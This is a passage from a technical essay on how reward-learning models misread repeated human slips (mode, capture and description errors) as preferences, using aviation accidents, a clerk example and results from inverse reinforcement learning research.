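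The investigators also asked whether the crew had wanted to descend fast, perhaps to see the ground sooner, and considered this highly improbable. Nobody mentioned such a plan on the voice recording, it contradicted the briefing, and the crew knew they were over high ground. A reward learner also has to infer whether a demonstrator intended an action, usually without a briefing or a voice recording.

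The setting itself was also evidence of a mode error. Pilots sometimes turn the knob quickly to start a descent and refine the value afterwards, so the captain might have made a rough setting and forgotten to correct it. The investigators thought this less likely, partly because the digits matched the planned angle exactly. A pilot who thought the autopilot was in angle mode would enter those digits every time, while an arbitrary error would rarely produce them. An observer who knows what the person was trying to do can therefore sometimes recognise a mode error from the action itself.

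The aircraft's recorders did not store what the autopilot panel displayed, so the investigators had to infer even the actual mode from other data. They concluded that speed mode was "almost certainly" on, and suggested that the authorities study the use of cockpit cameras. Recordings made for a learner can easily have the same gap if they contain the person's inputs and the results but not the device's state at each input.

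The accident also shows how a false belief about the mode can persist despite contrary evidence. The vertical speed indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash. Some ten seconds later, the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was going too fast, apparently without asking why. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism argues that people need a much stronger signal to notice something that does not fit their picture of the situation. Mode errors may therefore come in runs of several actions that all suit the wrong mode. In an example from the pedal experiments, the user typed three navigation letters into the text before switching modes. A demonstrator model that treated these as three independent errors would assign them far too low a probability.

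The investigators estimated that this type of error goes unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. They warned that such estimates are always too low, because they depend on what crews report. The figure is also much lower than the rate of slips each time a pilot sets a descent, because it includes hours in which nobody sets one and leaves out errors that crews catch at once. During training, pilots made this type of error fairly often. According to the FAA, Airbus later changed the display so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appears with all four digits.

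### Description errors and resemblance

According to Norman, description errors occur because an intention often describes its object incompletely. If a person reaching for the sugar bowl has in mind only an open container of a certain size, a coffee cup also fits that description. One of his informants put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size opening. Another threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket.

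He lists 11 such actions, along with five slips of the tongue. Someone who wanted rice from a glass jar instead poured cooking oil from another glass container into the measuring cup. A typist hit the space bar, the large bar at the bottom of the keyboard, instead of the tab, a large bar at the top. A driver who had just stopped the car unbuckled a watchband instead of the seatbelt.

People can also confuse objects because they are handled in the same way or belong to the same category. A seatbelt and a watchband look little alike, but both have to be unbuckled. A person who put a toothbrush away where the hairbrush belonged confused two objects of the same general kind. A learner that measured only visual similarity would miss such cases.

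Distance matters less in these examples than one might expect. Norman mentions only one case in which the right and wrong objects stood side by side, a glass and a cup. In five others, they were several feet apart, on opposite sides of a room or keyboard, under different feet, or in different rooms, as with the toilet and the laundry basket.

Distance may matter more on a control panel, where controls are close together and people often reach for them without looking. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones published a study of the errors pilots make with aircraft controls, including confusing one control with another. Norman used their collection but found some of the errors irrelevant to his purpose.

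The A320's autopilot panel shows both influences at once. Beside the knob for setting the descent was a button that displayed the altitude in metres. It was identical to the mode button in the middle of the panel, and neither button's purpose was clearly indicated. For a pilot about to turn the knob, the wrong button was closer than the right one. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism thought the layout made the two easy to confuse. If the crew pressed the wrong button near Strasbourg, a description error caused a mode error, because they would have believed that they had changed modes.

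On Norman's account, the consequences of choosing the wrong object should not affect whether someone makes the error, because a description like "the large bar at the edge of the keyboard" doesn't include what each bar does. His cases fit this well enough. One driver who meant to put the car in gear switched on the lights in daytime, which did no harm, and a motorcyclist pressed the gear lever instead of the brake, which could have done a great deal of harm.

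But these cases can't settle the matter. Norman put them in this category because the objects resembled each other, so they can't show how often wrong actions land on similar rather than dissimilar objects. They also don't include a comparison of the same pair of objects with different amounts at stake. People may take more care over a choice that could hurt them, as the novices in the vi experiment perhaps did. The cases do show that resemblance can lead a person to an option that is plainly worse for them, even when the difference in value is large.

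### Borderline cases

A mode error resembles the mistake of a shopper who crosses town on a Sunday to a shop that is closed. Both people do what they intended, but they act on a false belief. The person using the editor meant to type "edit" and did, but was wrong about which mode the editor was in.

The difference lies in how the person came to hold the belief. The shopper had considered whether the shop was open, or would at least have defended the belief if a friend had questioned it. The person at the editor had probably not thought about the mode at all, and a glance at a clear indicator would have corrected them. One test is to imagine asking the person, just before they act, which mode the device is in. The error is a slip if the question alone would have made them look and notice, and a mistake if they would have stood by the wrong answer because of something they had learned or worked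 out.

Near Strasbourg, the crew's false belief that angle mode was on could have arisen in three ways. They made a slip if they forgot to press the mode button, and a mistake if they misunderstood which modes went together. If they pressed the right button and it failed, they had done nothing wrong up to that point, since they had good reason to think that angle mode was on. In all three cases, they held the same belief, set the same number and wanted the same gentle approach, so a learner should infer the same goal. The cause does matter for predicting when the error will recur, because interruptions would make forgetting more likely, while a misunderstanding would also recur on flights without interruptions.

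The man who picked up his office phone and bellowed "Come in" is harder to classify. If this was a mode error, he thought someone had knocked. That would explain what he said but not why he picked up the receiver, so no single believed mode explains both actions.

Norman allows that an incomplete description may have contributed. If the man intended only to respond to whoever wanted him, both "Hello" and "Come in" would satisfy the intention. Capture is also possible.

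These explanations predict different patterns across many incidents, though one incident isn't enough to tell them apart. If the cause is capture, the error should be most common among people who get more visitors than calls, and they should seldom greet a visitor as if answering the phone. If the cause is an incomplete description, people should make both errors. If the man misread the situation, the error should be most likely when he was expecting somebody at the door.

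### What predicts each error

The best-supported predictor of mode errors is how easily the person can perceive the mode. The pedal and the pink screen both reduced errors in a controlled experiment. Sellen and colleagues also cite a 1986 study by Monk in which keystroke sounds that varied with the mode reduced mode errors by a third. However, a person can miss an indicator that is in view. The A320 displayed its mode in small letters on the panel and again on the main flight display, and the crew apparently noticed neither.

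The time since the mode last changed probably also matters, because people forget and other tasks intervene. One of Norman's informants had been dictating into a hand-held microphone for an hour, left the room to ask a question, then came back and picked up the telephone instead. At Strasbourg, the autopilot was still in the mode that had suited the previous stage of the flight. But none of the experiments varied this interval, so its effect on the slip rate is unknown.

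There is a similar gap in the evidence on whether people lose track of the mode more often when the device changes it by itself, though it seems obvious that they would. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism points out that the A320 marked each mode change with a box on the display for ten seconds, which a pilot who was not expecting a change could easily miss. The pedal experiments compared modes that the user had to maintain with modes that stayed on without effort. Participants made every change themselves, so the experiments didn't test the effect of automatic changes.

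A description error is more likely when another object resembles the right one in the features the person is using to find it. For controls on a panel, it is probably also more likely when the two are close together. A designer can measure distance from a recording of the screen or workspace. Resemblance is harder to measure because the designer doesn't know which features the person had in mind. The designer could start with each object's shape, label and function, and check which of these best predicts the errors people make.

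The clerk with the two ledgers could also be making a mode error or a description error. If both ledgers opened in the same window, with only a small label to tell them apart, the clerk could post an invoice to the old one believing the new one was open. If the menu listed them next to each other under similar names, the clerk could click on the wrong line. Either error would look the same in the recordings as a capture error. If the recordings included some tasks for which the old ledger was correct, the direction of the errors would help to separate these explanations. A habit formed over years with the old ledger would rarely lead the clerk to the new one by accident, but similar names could cause errors both ways.

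## How random-noise models turn a repeated slip into a preference

A learner's demonstrator model has to allow for errors, because otherwise a single slip by the clerk would eliminate the reward function the firm actually has in mind. The usual models, Boltzmann-rational and epsilon-noise, treat errors as random. One can calculate from their formulas how far a slip that recurs in one situation can mislead a learner.

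### The two formulas

Both models start from the value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*). This is the total reward a person can expect if they take action *a* in state *s* and choose well from then on. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of the action is

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′)),

where the sum covers every action *a*′ available in that state. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, likewise describe it as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning and AI alignment.

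Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels the sum. The odds between two actions therefore depend only on the gap between their values:

P(*a*) / P(*b*) = exp(β × [*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*)]).

A learner can invert this relationship to estimate the value gap as the logarithm of the odds divided by β. It cannot find the gap's absolute size because, as Pitis points out, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. If β is constant, the learner can still compare the gaps at different steps.

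In the epsilon-noise model, the person takes the best action except with probability ε, when they pick at random from all *n* actions, including the best one. Each wrong action therefore has probability ε/*n*, and the best action has the remaining probability. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the wrong one has probability 0.05 and the right one 0.95, so the error rate is lower than ε. As *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) explains, a person with ε = 1 would choose at random, rather than always wrongly as an error rate of 1 would mean. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) infers rewards with a model of this type, which gives one probability to every optimal action in a state and another to every suboptimal one.

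Some designers combine a Boltzmann formula with a constant error rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned reward functions from people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They added a 10 per cent chance of a random answer to the formula, reasoning that people have a constant probability of error, which does not fall to zero however different the clips are. With that addition, one choice between two options can never shift the odds by more than 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1.

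*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes how the learner gets from single actions to a reward function. For each candidate reward function, the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions by the candidate's prior probability, meaning its probability before the learner saw any recordings. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

### How slips depart from the formulas

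Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if errors are independent given the state and the reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A for four days although route B is better. If the reward function is fixed in advance, a Boltzmann-rational model predicts route B on the fifth day as confidently as it did on the first.

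Mode errors break this assumption most clearly. Suppose each of the three stray letters in the pedal experiments were a two-way choice with ε = 0.1. A learner would then shift the odds by a factor of 19³, or 6,859, for a single misjudgement of the mode, instead of by a factor of 19. Capture errors can also come in runs, as when James's absent-minded diner took off several garments on the way to bed. A description error usually affects only one action, but someone who often chooses between the same two similar buttons may well repeat it.

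Both models also use one parameter to set the level of error for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that designers usually treat β as a fixed constant, which amounts to assuming that people are equally reliable in every choice. A constant β lets the error rate vary only with the value gap, so two choices with equal gaps must have equal error rates. In the epsilon-noise model, the error rate is the same whatever the gap.

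Slip rates also vary for reasons other than the stakes. With the stakes unchanged, they rose in Hardwick's experiment when people had less time to prepare, and fell in the pedal experiments when people held the mode on. If the button that the Strasbourg crew may have pressed by mistake had been a different shape, crews would presumably have pressed it by mistake less often, though each mistaken press would have done just as much harm.

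Another problem is that capture, mode and description errors all favour particular wrong actions, while the epsilon-noise model makes all wrong actions equally likely. Under that model, a pilot who misses the mode button is as likely to press a dissimilar switch at the far end of the panel as the identical button nearby.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, some errors are more likely than others, but this depends only on the value of each action, not on practice or resemblance. The most likely error is the second-best action. Pitis observes that in this model the odds between two actions stay the same whatever other actions are available. If a manufacturer added a new button to a panel, the model would predict that the new button took presses from all the existing ones in proportion to how often each was pressed. With description errors, it would take presses mainly from the button it looked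 like.

The Boltzmann-rational model also predicts that serious errors will be extremely rare. The clerk gets 2 per cent of ordinary two-way choices wrong, odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the right answer. For a choice with three times as much at stake, the model raises those odds to 49³ to 1, so the clerk should go wrong about once in 118,000 times. That prediction would not hold for the user of Norman's editor, because the keystrokes that delete the manuscript are the best ones available in the mode the user believes is on.

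People do, to some extent, take more care when errors have worse consequences. Sellen and colleagues suggested that expert users made more mode errors because they could recover from them easily. But people can only be careful about a danger they notice, and their care would probably reduce errors across the whole task, not in exact proportion to the value of each keystroke.

### From a slip to a preference

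These departures do not all have the same consequences. Here is the argument that a random-noise model will infer a preference from a particular slip.

1. In some recognisable situation, the person slips into one particular wrong action more often than they take the right one.
2. The learner considers reward functions that make that action the best one in that situation, whatever they favour elsewhere.
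3. According to the demonstrator model, the best action in any situation is more probable than any other.
4. The learner multiplies the probabilities of the actions as if they were independent.
5. Therefore, as recordings of the situation accumulate in the same proportions, the odds in favour of a reward function that makes the slip the best action grow without limit.

Only the claim about how often the person slips is about people; the rest describes the learner and holds for both formulas. The best action is always the most probable one unless choice is completely random. Neither model can represent a person who usually does the wrong thing in a certain situation, so the learner must infer that whatever the person usually does there is right.

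The claim about people is also the easiest to doubt, because most slip rates that experimenters have measured are far below one half. The people making coffee chose wrongly after 4 per cent of mid-step interruptions. Participants in Rafei's switching task were right on 64 per cent of the trials with changed buildings, even with less than half a second to prepare.

But these are averages over many occasions, and a slip that is uncommon overall may be common in certain circumstances. The clerk picks the old ledger in 30 per cent of all recordings but in 86 per cent of those with a ringing phone. The more finely a designer divides the states, the more likely the learner is to isolate a situation in which most choices are slips. Adding detail to the state normally improves a model, but here it can lead the learner to infer a false preference that a cruder model would have avoided.

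Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a similar misreading that involves temptation. In their example, an agent ends up at a doughnut shop on two of three outings and at a vegetarian café on the other. A model with only random noise infers that the agent prefers the doughnut shop and must treat the café trip as noise. Their own model, which allows for people who plan to resist a temptation but give in when it is close, gives a 0.59 probability that the agent prefers the café.

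That is not much better than even, and three outings are very little evidence. Temptation is also a less clear case than a slip, because someone who gives in to a doughnut wants it at that moment, whereas the clerk never wants the old ledger.

### The clerk's odds

We can apply the epsilon-noise model to the clerk's 20 recordings with ε = 0.1, the same allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made. Each choice then has probability 0.95 if it matches the preference we assume the clerk has, and 0.05 if it does not.

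| What the clerk wants | Choices that match | Choices counted as errors | Probability of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new ledger always | 14 | 6 | 0.95¹⁴ × 0.05⁶ |
| The old ledger always | 6 | 14 | 0.95⁶ × 0.05¹⁴ |
| The old ledger when the phone rings, otherwise the new one | 19 | 1 | 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 |

Suppose first that the designer leaves the phone out of the state. The learner can then infer only which ledger the clerk wants in general. Each choice of the new ledger multiplies the odds in its favour by 19, and each choice of the old one divides them by 19. The final odds are 19⁸, or about 17 billion, to 1 in favour of the new ledger, which is the one the clerk wants.

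That success depends on the slips being in the minority. If the phone had rung more often and 12 of the 20 choices had been slips, the same calculation would have favoured the old ledger by 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1.

Now suppose that the state includes the phone. "Wants the old ledger when interrupted" explains five more choices than "always wants the new one", so the recordings favour it by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million to 1. Of the seven interrupted recordings, six favour this false explanation and one favours the true one. The 13 recordings without a call do not affect the ratio, because both explanations predict the new ledger in all of them.

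A designer might reasonably think it odd for a firm to want a different ledger whenever a phone rings, and set prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against that explanation. The posterior odds would still favor it by about 2,500 to 1.

Choosing ε more carefully doesn't solve the problem. The clerk's other 400 choices show an error rate of 2 per cent, which corresponds to ε = 0.04, so each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 49. A learner using this more accurate value would favour the false explanation by 49⁵, or about 280 million to 1. The more reliable the clerk is elsewhere, the lower the probability the learner assigns to six errors at this step.

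The designer would have to assume that the clerk got about one choice in five wrong, ten times the rate in the other recordings, to bring the odds down to 1,000 to 1, where the sceptical prior would just balance them. The learner could instead fit a separate error rate to this step under each explanation, 30 per cent if the clerk always wants the new ledger and 5 per cent if the clerk wants the old one when interrupted. The second explanation, which is false, would still be ahead by about 3,800 to 1 before the prior and by nearly 4 to 1 after it.

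Having more options makes the false explanation look even more likely. With ten ledgers and ε = 0.1, the right one has probability 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. If the clerk made the same 20 choices, the odds in favour of the false explanation would be 91⁵, or about 6 billion to 1. In this model, six random errors would hardly ever all land on the same one of the nine wrong ledgers, whereas six capture errors would.

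The learner's inference has some justification, because people sometimes depart from the obvious course on purpose, and a learner ought to notice when they do. In one experiment, Ho and colleagues asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. People who were simply doing the task took efficient routes, but those who knew that someone else would learn from watching them took detours across the safe colours, and some looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A learner that dismissed every repeated detour as a slip would have missed what these people were trying to teach.

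The same applies to the other clerk, who opened the old ledger on purpose because callers ask about past invoices. For that clerk, odds of 2.5 million to 1 would support the right conclusion. But neither formula allows for a clerk who slips whenever the phone rings, so the learner never compares that possibility with a deliberate choice.

### How much the step seems to matter

A learner using the Boltzmann-rational model also estimates how much better one ledger is than the other. This estimate can be wrong even when the learner ranks the two correctly.

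If the state leaves out the phone, the odds for the new ledger are 14 to 6, so the estimated value gap is ln(14/6)/β, or 0.85/β. The clerk's other choices were right 392 times and wrong 8 times, which gives a gap of ln(49)/β, or 3.89/β. The learner therefore estimates that choosing the correct ledger matters about a fifth as much as getting an ordinary step right, though the firm may care about both equally.

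This would affect a machine that had to weigh one aim against another. Suppose the new ledger is sometimes slow to open, and the learner has inferred that the delay is half as bad as an ordinary error. Unlike the clerk, the machine would then post the invoice to the old ledger whenever the new one was slow, even on days when the phone was silent.

If the state includes the phone, the learner also gets the sign wrong. In the interrupted recordings, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the old ledger, so the old ledger appears to be worth 1.79/β more than the new one whenever the phone rings, which is nearly half the value of an ordinary step. In the other 13 recordings, the clerk never chose the old ledger, so the estimate of the new ledger's advantage has no upper limit unless the prior rules out extreme values.

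Using a lower β in situations where people are less reliable doesn't help on its own. As long as β is positive, the more frequent choice still has the higher value, and the best-fitting gap in value grows as β falls. If β were a quarter of its usual level during phone calls, the learner would need a gap four times as large to explain the same six choices out of seven. A prior against large values would shrink the estimated gap but would not reverse it.

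Horter and colleagues propose a more selective adjustment. They use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected each choice a person made between two answers, and they set β lower for choices where bias is more likely. Because the estimate depends on the answer chosen as well as the question, a choice that avoids the bias on a difficult question keeps its full weight.

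Applying this to the clerk could reverse the result. The clerk chose the old ledger six times and the new ledger once, so the learner would favour the new ledger if β for each old-ledger choice were less than a sixth of β for the new-ledger choice. But the learner would first need some way to identify the six as probable slips. Horter and colleagues tested their method on questions with known correct answers, where the designer can check whether such judgements are accurate, but the clerk's recordings provide no similar check.

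Other designers estimate β from behaviour instead of assuming a value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tries this on simulated people with systematic biases. For the clerk, a single fitted value would scale both gaps by the same factor, so the ledger would still seem to matter only a fifth as much as an ordinary step.

### Why more recordings make the error worse

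More data corrects errors that come from chance, so further recordings would have diluted the clerk's six slips if they had been bad luck. But the slips have a cause, so further recordings will contain more of them.

Another 20 recordings in the same proportions would raise the odds in favour of the false explanation from 19⁵ to 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion to 1. Enough recordings would therefore outweigh even a strong prior against the false explanation. With a prior of a billion to 1 against it, the true explanation would still be ahead by about 400 to 1 after 20 recordings, but behind by about 6,000 to 1 after 40.

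Extra recordings of the clerk made only on quiet days would not help a learner whose state includes the phone. Both explanations predict the new ledger on those days, so the odds between them would not change. If the designer had left the phone out of the state, the same recordings would help, because they would reduce the overall share of slips.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found through simulations that a learner with the wrong model of a person can end up worse off than if it had learned nothing. They simulated people because they would have had no way of knowing a real person's true reward function. Each simulated person had a planning bias, such as short-sightedness or optimism, and moved through a world with ten states and two actions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and had to identify the person's reward function from 64 possibilities. When it assumed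 that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes gave the true reward function a lower probability than the prior had.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted person on a grid heads for a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a better one. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much. Planning biases are not slips, but they mislead the learner in the same way because they repeatedly push choices in one direction. Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that modeled the right type of bias often did much better than one that assumed random noise, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong.

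Departures from the formulas don't always ruin the inference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a small error in the demonstrator model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but also that the reward error is limited under mild assumptions.

### Predictions of real players

In 2022, Laidlaw and Dragan tested a Boltzmann-rational model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used the model to predict each player's next action from the game so far. Its predictions were no better than chance in any of the three kitchen layouts.

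The players often repeated the same inefficient action each time they returned to the same state, and the model kept predicting the better one. Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assumes that people choose a whole policy and then stick to it. The probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(β*J*(π)), where *J*(π) is the total reward the policy is expected to earn. Each observed action updates the probabilities of the policies, so after a player goes the long way round a counter once, the model predicts a higher chance that they will do it again. The policy model came close to the accuracy of behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy human actions. Behaviour cloning needed a separate set of human recordings from the same kitchen, while the policy model adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes.

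The comparison with chance makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it was. The players' most common action was "stay", meaning they did nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting it. Even a version of the policy model with no information about the reward appeared to do well this way. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, the Boltzmann model's predictions improved, though the policy model and behaviour cloning still did better.

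A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) recorded five people building houses in Minecraft and scored several models of their actions by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives a low probability to what people actually did. A model that approximated Boltzmann rationality scored 12.23, and the best behaviour-cloning model scored 1.89. The Boltzmann-like model was also far too efficient. After three minutes it had finished 79 per cent of a house, compared with 25 per cent for real people.

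In both games the researchers already knew the goal (delivering soup or building a particular house), so they could recognize inefficient actions and only had to test which model predicted them best. The studies are good evidence that people's errors do not follow the Boltzmann formula, but they don't show how to separate a slip from a preference when the goal is unknown. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but left testing this to future work.

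Their formula does suggest one way it might. Multiplying the probabilities of separate actions penalises the true explanation for every slip the clerk makes. If the clerk instead has a policy of picking the old ledger when the phone rings, the formula penalises that policy only once, for the reward it loses overall. As recordings accumulate, the odds in favour of the false explanation then approach a fixed limit instead of growing for ever. The odds would still favour the false explanation, because using the old ledger during phone calls earns more reward if that is what the firm wants.

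## When a random-noise model still gives the right answer

The argument against random-noise models applies only when people make a slip more often than they take the right action in some situation, and most slips are much rarer than that. When errors are rare, a learner can be wrong about their causes and direction and still work out what the person was trying to do.

Skalse and Abate turned this defence into two theorems. They imagine a learner that has watched someone long enough to know the exact probability of each action in each state. It then finds a reward function that would produce those probabilities if the person were Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate ask how the person's real behaviour can depart from that model while the learner still infers the right reward function.

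### The most common action

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 7 that the learner recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the person's most probable action is the best one in every state. If several actions tie for best, they must also tie for most probable. The theorem also requires the person to take every action at least occasionally, though Skalse and Abate expect most reasonable algorithms to work without this condition.

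The reason is fairly simple. A Boltzmann learner takes the value gap between two actions to be the logarithm of their odds divided by β. Whatever the odds, it can find a reward function that produces exactly those gaps. It chooses values *Q*(*s*, *a*) with the right gaps, lets *V*(*s*) be the highest value in each state, and sets

R(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the average of *V* over the states that may follow),

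where the discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Under this reward function, the best action in each state is the one the person takes most often.

This condition allows errors of any cause and slip rates that vary widely. With two options, the clerk could slip 1 per cent of the time at one step and 45 per cent at another, and the learner would still find the right policy. Capture, mode and description errors don't prevent this as long as they stay in the minority. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes people always act optimally is not robust to any departure from its model.

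For any behaviour, there is a reward function that fits it perfectly, so the designer cannot rely on a poor fit to show that the demonstrator model is wrong.

With more than two options, whether the learner gets the right answer also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a clerk with ten ledgers picks the right one only 40 per cent of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine, each gets less than 7 per cent and the learner still identifies the right ledger. If they are all capture errors, the old ledger gets 60 per cent and the learner chooses that instead.

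Theorem 7 does not directly cover the epsilon-noise model, which allows only two probability levels in each state and so can't match most people's behavior exactly. But a learner that seeks the best-fitting reward function, and can choose the best action in each state separately, will again pick the most common action.

The theorem also doesn't cover the model in which people seek both reward and randomness in their choices, which many researchers also call Boltzmann-rational. Under that model, a person may take an inferior action more often than the best one, and Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive condition for when its results are right. With this model, slips can mislead the learner even when they are a minority at every step.

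For example, suppose a firm would rather have its clerk type invoices in by hand than import them from a file. The clerk types 60 per cent of the invoices and imports the rest, picking the right ledger for 55 per cent of the typed invoices and 98 per cent of the imported ones. If every action has a predictable result, the random-noise model gives a sequence of actions a higher probability the higher its total reward. Importing to the right ledger makes up 39 per cent of the recordings and typing into the right ledger only 33 per cent, so the learner concludes that the firm prefers importing.

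### How much each step matters

If a machine can carry out the best policy, it only needs to identify that policy. Otherwise, it has to choose between imperfect policies, which requires ranking them correctly.

Theorem 8 is much stricter. A Boltzmann learner is guaranteed to recover the right ranking of all policies only if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner's only error is in β. A wrong β multiplies every value gap by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives that factor as the person's β divided by the learner's.

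The theorem allows β to depend on the reward function but not on the state. It therefore doesn't cover a slip rate that rises when the phone rings, or one that is higher at the ledger menu than elsewhere. The higher rate at the menu made the choice of ledger seem only a fifth as important as an ordinary step.

Suppose the firm cares twice as much about the ledger as about an ordinary step. It would then prefer a machine that used the new ledger but got one ordinary step wrong to a machine that used the old ledger but got everything else right. The learner would rank these two machines in the opposite order, even though it has correctly inferred that the new ledger is the right one.

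| How the person departs from the learner's Boltzmann-rational model | Best policy | Ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| β is different, but the same in every state | Right | Right |
| Slip rates vary, but the best action is always the most common | Right | No guarantee |
| A slip is more common than the best action in one state | Wrong in that state | Wrong |

### Conditions on the data and the environment

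Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data. With only a few recordings, slips can outnumber right choices by chance. If the slip rate at some step is 30 per cent and the learner has seven recordings of it, the probability of this is 13 per cent. In a task with ten such steps, the probability that it happens at least once is 74 per cent.

One remedy is to have the learner choose the most informative situations for the person to demonstrate. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives the first guarantee for this approach that the learned policy will probably be close to the best one despite noisy demonstrations. But more demonstrations can only correct for an unlucky sample, not for a slip that the person makes more often than the right action.

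The state must also include everything that affects what the person wants. Leaving the phone out of the state helps if the clerk uses the old ledger by mistake, but it hides the pattern if the clerk deliberately chooses the old ledger during calls. To be safe under Theorem 7, a designer needs a state that includes everything relevant to the person's wants and in which slips are still a minority of the actions. The designer can't check that slips are a minority without already knowing which actions are slips.

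Both theorems also assume a fixed policy. If the clerk slips 60 per cent of the time in the first month with the new ledger and 10 per cent by the sixth, the learner's answer depends on which month the recordings come from.

Even if the learner meets all these conditions, its reward function may fail in a new environment. Skalse and Abate show that even when the demonstrator model is exactly right, the standard models cannot guarantee the right optimal policies if the effects of actions or the discount factor change. The guarantee holds only if nothing but the starting state changes.

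Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the error can be as large as their measure allows after a tiny change in a single state. For example, if clicking "Post" succeeds half the time, a reward of 1,000 for success and −1,000 for failure averages zero, just like a reward of zero for both. The clerk would behave identically under either reward function, so the two can't be distinguished from recordings. If an upgrade raises the success rate to 51 per cent, clicking "Post" is worth 20 under the first reward function and still zero under the second.

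Demonstrations from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also allows for a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the goal. If a single reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers about as well as the person does. Capture errors may well violate this condition, because a habit can take over in a familiar environment and have no effect in another.

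The learner also needs to know what each action does, and Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to an error about this. Mode errors resemble this problem because a person who is wrong about the mode acts as if the keys did something else. Theorem 7 still covers a person who occasionally loses track of the mode, but not one who is usually wrong about it.

### Fitting beta with few demonstrations

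The value of β can matter a good deal in practice, although Theorem 8 makes it look unimportant. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their simulated people crossed a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, and the learner had to infer each colour's reward from five demonstrations. One version of the learner set β to 1. Another first fitted β to demonstrations of four known reward functions. A third used an exact model of the person's bias.

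The score was regret, which is 0 if a machine using the inferred reward does as well as one using the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than chance. Fitting β reduced regret when people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but made no difference when they were too optimistic about their chances. In simulated people with both of the first two biases, average regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with β fitted and 0.05 with the exact model. Fitting β achieved about four-fifths of the exact model's reduction in regret, although standard errors of around 0.1 make that figure rough.

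These results don't contradict Theorem 8. The learner had very little data, so a β that was too high made it overconfident. It also had to choose among reward functions of the same overall size, so it couldn't make up for a wrong β by shrinking the rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. If the person acts perfectly, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. But if the person chooses poorly, the probability the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Guessing low is sensible for slips too, since a lower β would leave the learner less certain of a false preference, though it would not correct the preference.

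They also tested seven real people, after telling them what each colour was worth. The game moved six steps a second, and anyone who failed to press a key in time kept sliding in the same direction. Fitting β significantly improved what the learner inferred from these demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no detectable difference when people compared two finished routes without a time limit (p = 0.34), which they did almost perfectly.

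This is probably the most relevant of these experiments to slips, because people knew the goal and acted under time pressure, but Ghosal and colleagues did not sort the errors by cause. Some may have been late key presses and others poor planning. Some could even have been capture errors, since the colours' values changed after every five demonstrations. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

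### Small errors in the demonstrator model

A nearly correct demonstrator model can still lead to a badly wrong reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan first examine a worst case. For any set of recordings with actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. They sharply raise the probability of the recorded actions, within intervals so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes.

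Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and nothing about slips suggests otherwise. A habit or a confusing button can make an action more likely, but neither depends on which actions someone happened to record.

Their optimistic result limits the average error in the reward:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

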